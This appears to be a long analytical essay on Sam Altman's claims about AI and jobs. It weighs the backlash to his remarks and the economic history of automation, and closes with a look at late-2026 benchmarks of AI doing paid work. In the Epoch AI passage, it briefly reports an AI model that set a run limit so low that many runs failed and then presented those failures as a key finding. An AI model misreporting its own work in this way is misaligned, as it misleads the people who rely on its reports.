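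Altman's post did not mention jobs and, read alone, is a polite tribute to a difficult craft. But Tangermann pointed out in *Sam Altman Thanks Programmers for Their Effort, Says Their Time Is Over* that the software company Atlassian was cutting 1,600 jobs at the time, and that the payments company Block had dismissed almost half its staff. A month earlier, Altman had reportedly named software engineering as the most threatened profession. Programmers who took the post as a farewell were going only slightly beyond what he wrote.

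One user replied to Altman's post thanking coders, "Nice to know that our reward is our jobs being taken away." Another suggested that he also thank the artists who had painted complex images stroke by stroke. A third, cited in Newser's *Altman's Thank-You Note to Coders Does Not Go Over Well* (2026), took him to mean that programmers should pack their bags because AI would now write all new software. Others insulted him. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman's thank-you to coders draws the memes* added that OpenAI had trained its models on huge amounts of code written by the people he was thanking, and that the post made their craft sound outdated.

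One reply, from a user called Nyx, was about security rather than tone. Nyx argued that people can check handwritten code line by line, but when AI produces code in bulk, its nominal author may be unable to explain why it works, and nobody is measuring how that affects security. If Nyx is right, employers may have a reason to keep people who understand software even when they write very little of it, though this only helps programmers if employers will pay for that understanding.

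### The April attack and the appeal for calm

Altman addressed the public's fears about AI again in April. On Friday 10 April a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The suspect had written about human extinction, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to 'great anxiety' over AI* (2026), so the attack should not be counted as a reaction to Altman's remarks about work. In a blog post that day, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that people were witnessing perhaps the largest change to society ever. He also called for new policy to help with a difficult economic transition (Fortune, 2026) and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

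Some writers condemned the violence but thought this last request odd. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, recalled that in 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that in 2025 he had compared his industry's work to the Manhattan Project. Newton asked why people should stay calm if they believed him. Malik (2026), in *Eat Your Words*, agreed with Kyle Chayka of *The New Yorker*, who had similarly argued that Altman himself was at fault for the tone of the debate.

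People accuse Altman of ignoring workers when he plays down the danger to jobs and of frightening them when he stresses it, so he could hardly satisfy both groups by choosing his words better. But many of his critics object to what OpenAI does, which he has more control over than how people react to his remarks.

### Profiting from the disruption

Altman's company, OpenAI, sells the AI that he says people will find very hard to outwork. Employers may well take his warning to workers as a reason to buy its products. The day before Altman thanked the programmers, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives wanted to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff that "we really have to nail productivity".

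The line might also harm workers even if it isn't true. Alex Hanna, a researcher who studies the social effects of AI, said in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) that companies use the threat of replacement as "leverage". A worker who believes a machine could soon do her job may accept a smaller raise, even if the machine would do it badly. Many workers also believe they supplied the material for their own replacements without being asked or paid.

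Altman's warning could be correct even if it helps OpenAI make money. He was describing the dangers of machine intelligence years before ChatGPT, and his 2021 prediction that power would shift from labour to capital was unlikely to win many customers. If he now stopped talking about job losses, people would have good reason to accuse him of hiding them. According to Newser, he also said in 2025 that he was less interested in replacing programmers than in making them "10x productive". That is a more attractive aim, but OpenAI earns money whether employers use the gain to write more software or to employ fewer programmers.

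So the profit motive is a reason to check what Altman says about GPUs, but not to assume it's false. The profit motive matters more for the complaint about training data. The programmers and the food writer who made that complaint were asking what OpenAI owes them, which doesn't depend on whether Altman's forecasts are accurate.

### Presenting a choice as fate

In the keynote, Altman said that current jobs "are going to get disrupted", without saying who would disrupt them. People decide to build and buy the systems, and managers decide whether to use the time saved to dismiss workers, shorten their hours or give them other work. Governments decide how easy each of these choices is. If Altman describes the result as if nobody chose it, workers can only prepare for it, and nobody has to justify it to them. Wong made a related point about energy. Altman had said the world must build clean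 power very quickly because it now uses so much AI, and Wong replied that the industry could also wait.

In New Delhi, Altman was asked about OpenAI's strategy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems while they are still developing so that society can adapt to them. He said that "we take the tradeoff of empowering people" and accept that society will have to wrestle with something new. He saw the alternative as OpenAI keeping the power to itself and promising a particular outcome. This openly admits that the company is making a choice. But he also called spreading the tools widely "the only path ahead", which implies that there is no choice, and he did not consider a slower release with more help for the people affected.

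A stronger defence is that OpenAI has competitors. If it stopped selling a coding agent, employers would buy one from Anthropic or Google, and programmers would be no safer. This is probably true of any one company acting alone, but it doesn't show that the outcome is fixed, because a law can bind every company at once. Altman himself wrote in April that it is important that "the democratic process remains more powerful than companies."

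Newton liked that sentence but thought OpenAI's conduct contradicted it. According to Platformer, the company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. These measures are mainly about safety and liability, so they don't show how OpenAI would respond to a law about layoffs. Companies are allowed to lobby, but it is hard to tell workers that voters will decide the pace of change while spending money to influence legislators.

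### Taking the long view

Altman's 500-year comparison leaves out the years between losing an old job and getting a better one, when workers still have to pay rent. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) made a harsher version of this complaint about his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which, on its reading, claims there are no real downsides because people quickly get used to things. People do get used to things, but they may still end up poorer.

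Haksar makes a more serious form of the objection in her article, although she addresses it to AI optimists in general. She accepts that the Industrial Revolution eventually improved the lives of the poor, but credits this largely to the welfare state and to laws protecting workers from extreme exploitation. If she is right, an optimist who cites that improvement should also explain who will provide the equivalent protections this time. In his sentence about always finding new and better things to do, Altman doesn't say who that would be, which makes the improvement sound automatic.

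Altman has never denied that the transition may hurt. Shein reported that he worried about the short term even in the October 2025 interview where his comments about "real work" angered people. He expected the social contract to change significantly, especially if the transition was fast, but added, "I'm so willing to bet on human drives being what they are."

That answers the charge that he has forgotten about the transition, but "bet" is an unfortunate word because Altman will still be rich if he loses, and most of what he is betting belongs to people who did not agree to it. His best defence would be a detailed account of how society will compensate them. Whether OpenAI's proposals provide one is a separate question.

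### Measuring people by their output

If people are judged by whether they can "outwork" a machine, or produce more than it does, those who can't may feel that they have lost some of their standing as well as their income. The energy comparison seemed to confirm the worst reading of the keynote, because Altman spoke of childhood as energy spent on training and of an adult as a device for answering questions. Wong replied that to "train a human" is to live a life, which includes struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering in search of beauty.

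The older remark about "real work" also raised the suspicion that Altman thinks some people's work doesn't count. His defenders said he was describing a wider truth about repetitive and bureaucratic work, and TechRadar mentioned the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote that many people work in "bullshit jobs" they secretly think have little social value. Later studies gave Graeber's claim mixed support. A worker who privately thinks her job is pointless may still need the salary, and may not want to hear that it's pointless from Altman, whose product could replace her.

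The sentences omitted from the shortened quotations help Altman more here than anywhere else. The keynote's exception for caring about other people implies that people matter to each other for reasons unrelated to how much they produce, which is close to what Vembu and Wong want him to say. At the *Indian Express* event, he was answering a question about electricity, for which energy per answer is a sensible unit. His comparison of AI's energy use with a person's does not imply that he thinks people are machines.

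Altman could have compared one answer with another without bringing in childhood or evolution. He said nearly the same thing to *Forbes India*, which suggests, as Wong says, that he liked the argument and had thought about it. But this is weak evidence that he values people only for their output. The practical worry is whether employers will. Altman can sincerely believe that people are worth more than their work and still sell a product that makes it cheaper for employers to treat them as if they aren't.

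### Opinion in the United States

Surveys show that unease about AI is common, and not limited to the small, self-selected group who insulted Altman online. A Gallup poll of Americans in Generation Z, roughly those in their teens and twenties, found that more than half use AI regularly. Fewer than a fifth feel hopeful about it, about a third say it makes them angry and nearly half say it makes them afraid, Roytburg reported in April 2026. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, put this down partly to the shrinking job market and said that the oldest members of the generation were the angriest. A survey of voters of all ages that Platformer cited the same month found that a majority thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful to people. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years,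 whereas Altman told Goenka in New Delhi that he thought there would be a lot of jobs.

People are often angry about AI for reasons other than jobs. Hanna thought most angry people were ordinary consumers "who were promised one thing" and got another. By one count that Roytburg gives, local groups had blocked at least $18 billion of American data-centre projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion. They usually complained about electricity bills, water, noise and property values. Altman had promised in the keynote that AI would make many things much cheaper. People living near a data centre whose electricity bills have gone up have some reason to doubt that, whatever happens to their jobs.

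## Whether technology has always created new and better work

When Altman said that "we always find new and better things to do", he claimed both that new work appears when technology destroys old work and that the new work is better. A worker hoping for reassurance would probably also hear that the people who lose the old jobs get the new ones. Altman didn't say this, though the word "we" makes that easy to miss. It also doesn't follow from his two claims, because a society can find better work over three generations even if nobody who lost a job at the start ever does.

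There is good evidence that new work has appeared, at least in the United States since 1940. Whether that work was better depended on the period and the worker's education. People who lost their jobs to machines often ended up worse off, even where younger people did fine.

### How new tasks can make up for automation

In the keynote, Altman expected people to stay busy because they will still be driven to be useful, create and compete. That is a reason for people to want work, but not for anyone to pay them. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) offers an economic reason why paid work might keep appearing. In its model, an economy's output comes from many tasks, and people do some of them while machines do the rest.

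In a simplified example with invented numbers, an economy has 100 tasks, and customers spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do the other 40. Workers then earn 60 per cent of national income, and the owners of the machines earn 40 per cent.

Now suppose that inventors automate ten of the tasks that people do. Workers' share of income falls to 50 per cent, which economists call the displacement effect. This doesn't have to make workers poorer, because automation also raises output. If national income grows from 100 to 130, the workers' half is worth 65, more than the 60 they had before. If it grows only to 110, they get 55. Workers can therefore lose income when a machine is just good enough to replace them but adds little to output.

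New tasks raise labour's share of income. Suppose ten new tasks that people do better than machines replace ten old tasks that machines were doing. People now do 60 tasks again, and their share of income returns to 60 per cent. Economists call this the reinstatement effect. Whether labour's share rises or falls over time depends on whether new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones, hence the "race" in the title.

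In the model, new tasks can also keep pace with automation because automation makes labour cheaper, which makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for people to do. This is a better argument than Altman's "always" because it explains why employers would create jobs. But the correction could take decades, and it works only if people have an advantage over machines in the new tasks when those tasks appear.

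Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated how strong the two effects had been in the United States. They couldn't observe tasks directly, so they used industry data to infer how the division of work between people and machines had changed. They found that employment had grown more slowly since roughly the late 1980s because automation had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks had done less to make up for it. Slower productivity growth also contributed, because it left less extra output to compensate workers.

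The balance had therefore moved against American workers long before ChatGPT existed. New tasks were still appearing, so this doesn't refute Altman. But the process had weakened over thirty years, so it doesn't support the word "always" very well.

### New job titles since 1940

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues looked for new work more directly, by comparing successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 job titles. The Bureau asks people to write down their occupation, and its clerks use the index to sort the answers. When clerks keep finding a title that fits nothing in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers excluded titles that merely reworded old ones. The new titles they found include "Airplane designer," added in 1950, and "Technician, wind turbine," added in 2010.

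"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that roughly 60 per cent of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The figure was 74 per cent for professionals and 46 per cent for production workers. The 60 per cent estimate is probably the best single number supporting Altman's claim that new things to do keep turning up.

This finding is a rough estimate, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge, and "most of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940" overstates it. The Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each detailed title, so they had to assume that if 30 per cent of the titles in an occupation are new, 30 per cent of its workers hold new titles. They checked this against the full records of the 1940 census. Occupations with more new titles did have more people working in those titles, but the number of people rose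 less than in proportion.

A new title also doesn't always mean a new kind of work. The bureau added "Mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "Sommelier" in 2010, but people had done both jobs for a long time, in numbers too small for the index. This makes no difference to someone who needs a job, since a small trade that grows into a large one still provides work. But it matters for Altman's argument that nobody can imagine the jobs of the future, because people in 1940 could easily have imagined a sommelier's work.

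The index also can't be used to measure how much old work disappeared while new work was arriving, because the bureau rarely removes titles that are no longer in use.

The finding about where new work comes from fits Altman's argument least well. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, as with a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, as with a 1999 patent for a way to strengthen fingernails, which gave nail technicians something more to sell. A patent could count as both.

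New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmenting patents. Automating patents did not predict new titles, and employment shrank in the occupations most exposed to those patents. To test whether the inventions caused these changes, Autor and colleagues looked only at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and got similar results.

Altman said that technology always disrupts jobs and that we always find new things to do, as though the disruption led to the new work. In these data, disruption and new work mostly come from different inventions. A mail-sorting machine destroys work without creating much, at least for people in the same occupation, and new jobs appear only after somebody invents something else. A period with many inventions that replace work and few that create it could therefore destroy more work than it creates. Since 1980, automation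 appears to have reduced employment more strongly than before, while augmentation has not created jobs any faster. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude for them to be sure of this.

Not all new work comes from technology. Tattooers, hypnotherapists, conference planners and drama therapists entered the index because people's tastes, incomes or ages had changed. New titles also depend on demand. When Chinese imports reduced demand for what some American occupations produced, those occupations gained fewer new titles, even after Autor and colleagues accounted for the patents. These findings give some support to Altman's premise that human wants keep growing, but they also mean that the creation of new work can slow when customers spend less.

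### Whether the new work was better

Between 1940 and 1980, new work in the United States appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many factory and office jobs with middling pay. After 1980, fewer of these new middle-paid jobs appeared. New professional jobs made up for the whole decline among workers with degrees, but for those without degrees, most of the replacement was in low-paid personal and health services, with only a modest rise in professional work.

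American incomes in general rose enormously between 1940 and 2018, so a home care worker in 2018 wasn't necessarily worse off than a factory worker in 1940. But a factory worker who lost her job in 1995 would have compared her next job with the one she had just lost. Pay is also only part of what makes work better, and Altman didn't say whether by "better" he meant higher pay, more safety, shorter hours or more interesting work.

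Altman's historical example at the *Indian Express* event was the Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared standard estimates of British output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living. He found that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

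A rise of 12 per cent over sixty years is about 0.2 per cent a year. Someone who started work in 1780 would probably have died before pay began to catch up. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen estimated that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled.

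In Allen's explanation, the new technology raised the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved and invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the technology, wages rose along with output. Nandita Haksar, who criticised the summit's treatment of workers, credited the eventual improvement largely to the welfare state and labour laws. But British wages started to catch up around 1840, long before the welfare state, so the welfare state can't explain why they did. Labour laws may still explain other improvements, such as shorter hours and fewer children in factories.

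Newer estimates make the pause look milder, with a much smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used improved output estimates and found that output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, not 46 per cent. He also noted that real wages rose by 18 per cent over those years on Allen's own cost-of-living index.

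Crafts also disputes the idea that profits grew at workers' expense. On his figures, labour's share of income rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, and the growing share of profits came out of land rents. Workers could keep their share of income and still see their living standards lag behind output, because the cloth and other manufactures that Britain produced got much cheaper compared with the food and other things that workers bought.

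Crafts argues that Britain's Industrial Revolution is not a good example of new technology sharply reducing labour's share of income. But he also finds that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4 per cent a year in the sixty years after 1770, so workers had a long time to adjust to a slow change. Altman expects AI to make the economy grow much faster than it does now, and Britain's experience offers little evidence about how people cope with that.

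Historians still disagree about the wages. Crafts mentions two other estimates, in which real earnings rose by 35 and 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. If either is right, there was hardly a pause, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data behind them. He also notes that Britain's population was growing so fast that wages would probably have fallen sharply in an earlier century, which makes even a small rise an achievement.

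According to one report of the *Indian Express* event, Altman said that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong". On Allen's or Crafts's figures, a worker in 1790 who doubted that machines would make her much richer was right for most of her life. Her great-grandchildren were much better off, but she did not benefit from their higher wages.

### What happened to the people who lost their jobs

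National averages can't show what happened to the people whose work the machines took over. The handloom weavers are the most famous case in Britain, and for about forty years their experience would have supported Altman's argument.

In the 1780s, factories began to spin cotton yarn cheaply, and women who had spun at home lost that work. But at first only people could weave the extra yarn into cloth. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, reports that demand for weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. He estimated their incomes from the price of cloth, the cost of yarn and how much cloth a good weaver could make in a week. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage, but from the late 1790s weavers earned much more than labourers for about twenty years.

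A machine had destroyed one kind of work and created much more of another, and the extra work paid well. But the high pay also made it worthwhile to replace the weavers. The first power looms were not very good, and mill owners would have had less reason to use them, and inventors less reason to improve them, if weavers had been cheaper. Between about 1815 and 1845, the share of cotton cloth made on power looms rose from 5 per cent to 95 per cent. Weavers' wages collapsed in the 1820s, and most of their jobs disappeared over the next two decades.

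Allen's account suggests that good new jobs can be unusually exposed to automation, because replacing an expensive worker saves more money. This doesn't mean that all well-paid work will be automated, but Altman's sentence leaves out the possibility that the new and better work is itself temporary.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied American telephone operators and could separate the people who lost their jobs from those who came after them. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a board. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half the country's network, and callers there began to dial for themselves.

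AT&T introduced dial telephones one city at a time, and similar cities often switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, got them in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore use cities that had not yet switched to estimate what would have happened without automation. They studied more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, because AT&T hired almost all its operators from this group.

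After a changeover, the number of these young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. Those who reached working age after the change became typists, secretaries or food service workers instead, and there was no sign that local wages had dropped much. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as evidence of new work. This shift happened within a few years and is close to what Altman predicts.

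The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked them between censuses using family trees from the website FamilySearch, because many women changed their names when they married. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that did and did not automate. By the next census, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had automated. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, automation raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.

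These effects may look small for the loss of an entire occupation, partly because many young women at the time left paid work when they married, whether or not their job still existed. According to a 1933 US government report, 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had work a year later, including 18 who were back at the telephone company. Many of the women had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

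In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a later summary of the research, Feigenbaum and Gross wrote that fears for young people in the 1920s and 1930s were misplaced, but that automation is "not entirely benign" for the workers it replaces. Altman's "we" includes both the nineteen-year-old who found work as a typist and the thirty-year-old telephone operator who never worked again.

The circumstances also favoured a quick recovery. Operators made up only about 2 per cent of employed young women in these cities, and a telephone switch could not do the office jobs that later young women took instead. Recovery was weaker where other employers had less use for young women, as in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression. If a technology affects operators, typists and secretaries at the same time, young people have fewer other jobs to take. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that dial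 switching removed jobs more abruptly than most automation is likely to today, and that local economies still adjusted. That is a reasonable point about a single occupation, but less so if many change together.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics, thought that past experience might be a poor guide to how computers would affect work. He compared workers with horses, arguing that there is no more reason to assume displaced workers will find jobs in another industry than there was to assume displaced horses would (quoted on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015).

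The comparison with horses is a good reply to anyone who relies on the word "always". In 1910, after decades of rapid technological change, Americans still depended on horses for farming, transport and war. Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies digital technology, imagines someone in the early 1900s dismissing fears for the horse as a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The phrase plays on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains only a fixed amount of work. That person could have cited a good historical record, but in just over half a century the number of horses in the United States fell by nearly 88 per cent, to three million.

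Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also pointed out that productivity statistics can mislead. If a country's harvest stays the same while farmers replace horses with tractors, the harvest per horse rises, even though horses are becoming a worse bargain every year compared with tractors. Similarly, an employer who dismisses half the staff and makes the same amount with machines doubles output per worker, but the remaining workers' jobs are not necessarily safer.

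Leontief's warning has mostly proved wrong so far. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982, when he seemed to be right, but has generally stayed far below that level since. Median real wages have not fallen as he feared, either. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention two other pessimists who were wrong about the twentieth century. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted widespread technological unemployment, and in 1965 the economic historian Robert Heilbroner wrote that machines were gradually making human labour redundant.

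Altman can fairly cite these failed predictions, which are a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts that work will end by a particular date. But they can't show that work will never end, because horses' record of staying in work through technological change looked just as good in 1910.

Another reply is that people, unlike horses, have rights and property. They can buy shares in the companies that make the machines or vote to tax those companies, so they might live well even if machines did most of the work. This is a serious answer to the fear that people will starve, although many people own no shares. But people living on dividends or public payments would not be the new workers Altman has described in his interviews, so the reply doesn't address whether there will be jobs.

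The reply most relevant to work is that people can learn. Horses were useful mainly because they could pull and carry, and once engines could do both more cheaply, horses could not learn other jobs. People have moved from farms to factories to offices, learning new tasks each time. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, this ability helps workers because people are better at new tasks than the existing machines are.

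This explains why Leontief was wrong about the computers of his own time. Whether it also applies to AI depends on whether AI can learn the new tasks.

### Machines that can learn the new work

A power loom could only weave cloth and a telephone exchange could only connect calls, so a new kind of task was almost certain to go to a person. But the same AI model can write software, draft contracts and answer customers. If a new task consists of working with information, and an employer can describe it or provide examples, an AI system might be able to do it almost as soon as the task exists.

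In the example with 100 tasks, automation left people with 50. Ten new tasks then brought them back to 60, but only because people did them. If machines do the new tasks instead, new work still appears, as Altman predicts, but people still have 50 tasks and workers' share of income stays where it was.

The census figures can't rule out that this has already begun. Autor and colleagues write that automation may well create new tasks for machines, but they can't measure them because the census records only people's occupations. Their finding that most Americans work under new job titles therefore reflects only the new tasks that went to people.

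AI could break the historical pattern without taking every new task immediately. The handloom weavers' boom began in the 1780s, and their wages collapsed in the 1820s. The first American telephone exchange opened in 1878, and most of the automation came after 1920. The weaving boom and the job of telephone operator each lasted about forty years before machines took over the work, long enough for a person to learn the trade and spend a career in it. If AI shortens that time to three or four years, new jobs may keep appearing at the same rate, but few people will be able to make a career of one, and workers would have less reason to pay for training.

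Earlier pessimists thought they were seeing something similar. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) revisits a 1982 essay in which Leontief wrote that computers were taking over white-collar work, starting with simple mental tasks and then complex ones. The computers of the time mostly followed instructions people had written, and people kept finding tasks that nobody could write down as instructions. In 1982 that was a good reason to expect new work for people, but it is a weaker one for systems that learn from examples.

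Altman gave an example of how quickly this can happen. According to Dailymotion's transcript, he told the New Delhi audience that AI systems had struggled with school mathematics when he last visited India, a little over a year earlier, but could now do research-level mathematics and produce new results in theoretical physics. Research is work that nobody has done before, and a person usually needs many years of education to contribute to it.

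Altman also forecast that superintelligence would at some point outdo any executive or the best scientists. A large part of an executive's job is deciding what a company should do next, and scientists are paid to find out things that nobody knows. If machines eventually do both better than anyone, people probably won't keep a general advantage in learning unfamiliar work. People had that advantage over looms, tractors and telephone exchanges, so in that case Altman can't rely on what happened after earlier inventions.

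The contradiction is only partial. Altman gave no date for the abilities he described, and the historical evidence remains relevant until AI has them, though that evidence includes long waits and displaced workers who never recovered. A machine that does a task better than a person isn't necessarily the cheapest way to do it, and employers may have reasons to hire people even if machines are better at everything. A machine's superior intelligence also may not matter where customers want a human being. The census index includes many such jobs, such as hypnotherapist and drama therapist, and an ageing population has created more work in personal services.

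But these arguments depend on costs and preferences, and history alone can't establish what those will be with machines as capable as the ones Altman expects. Altman used the precedent to support his optimism about the long term, which worried him less than the short term. That order of concern was right for earlier machines, because the worst losses came first and the general improvement came later. But if his forecast is correct, the precedent is a better reason for optimism about the next few years, when AI still can't do much of the new work, than about the distant future.

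## Whether people can outwork a GPU, and where they need not

By late 2026 AI could do a good deal of the work that people do on computers, though it still failed at much of the rest. A worker who can't keep up with a machine may still be worth employing, because the machine's time costs money and its owner may have something more profitable for it to do. Economists mostly accept this, but they disagree about whether the work left for people would pay enough to live on.

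### How much paid work AI can complete

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created, is probably the closest thing to a direct test of Altman's line about outworking a GPU. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it.

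When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, compared with roughly 21 per cent each for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats this gain as sufficient evidence that the model can handle tasks that AI previously could not.

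The score rose about sixteenfold in roughly a year, to 41.3 per cent. It can't rise that much again, because the maximum is 100 per cent, and Hinchcliffe warns against reading it as the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove. But someone who concluded from the first results that AI couldn't do freelance work would have been badly out of date within months.

The failures can be hard to spot. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, the agent scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, while human judges gave it 6.25 per cent. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch the fake picture, and the AI judge wasn't good enough at operating the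 software. At least with those models, clients needed a person to check whether the work was any good.

Results also depend heavily on the kind of work in the test. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reported that graders in autumn 2025 rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human expert's on nearly half of these tasks. At the time, the best agent could finish only one freelance project in forty. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and argued that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Professionals also have to work out what a client wants, and a test with a clear brief leaves out some of that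 work.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, is much harder. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields where its makers expect the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3 per cent, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4. Safety filters lower both scores by blocking some tasks in fields like biology and cybersecurity. Because the makers deliberately chose difficult work, the 19 per cent score is weak evidence of how much ordinary office work AI can do.

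Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

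Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A lot of automation will probably happen this way. A model that meets most of an employer's requirements saves some time but leaves a person in charge of the task, until a slightly better model meets all of them and the person is no longer needed for it. Modest progress in the models could therefore suddenly affect a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and none met the standard for an Epoch employee.

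AI agents have worked alone for longest in software. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the estimate was about 4.9 hours, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will care more about the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which is always much shorter.

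Even these figures are becoming less useful as the models improve, because the test is becoming too easy for them. As early as January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure.

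Time horizons also don't carry over to other work. On the freelance projects, the models did no worse on jobs that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly. A worker therefore can't judge how safe a task is from automation by how long it takes or how hard it feels.

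Most jobs also include tasks that none of these tests cover. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Altman's "in many ways" is fair on this evidence. His "very hard" is so far too strong for most of the work in the harder tests, though that may change soon.

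### What the machine's work costs

The freelance projects cost clients a little under $600 each on average, for about 25 hours of work. In the mid-2026 test, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. A hundred projects would have cost at most $15,000 and produced about 16 acceptable results, so each acceptable result could have cost as much as $950. Fable 5 might well have been more expensive than the freelancers, even before paying someone to check which results were acceptable.

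At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same $15,000 would buy 41 acceptable results at no more than about $365 each, which is clearly less than the freelancer's fee. This calculation is rough because $150 was a limit that many attempts didn't reach, the newer test may have had a different limit, and the projects that AI completes may be the cheaper ones. But it shows how a machine can become cheaper than a person by becoming more reliable, even if it costs the same to run.

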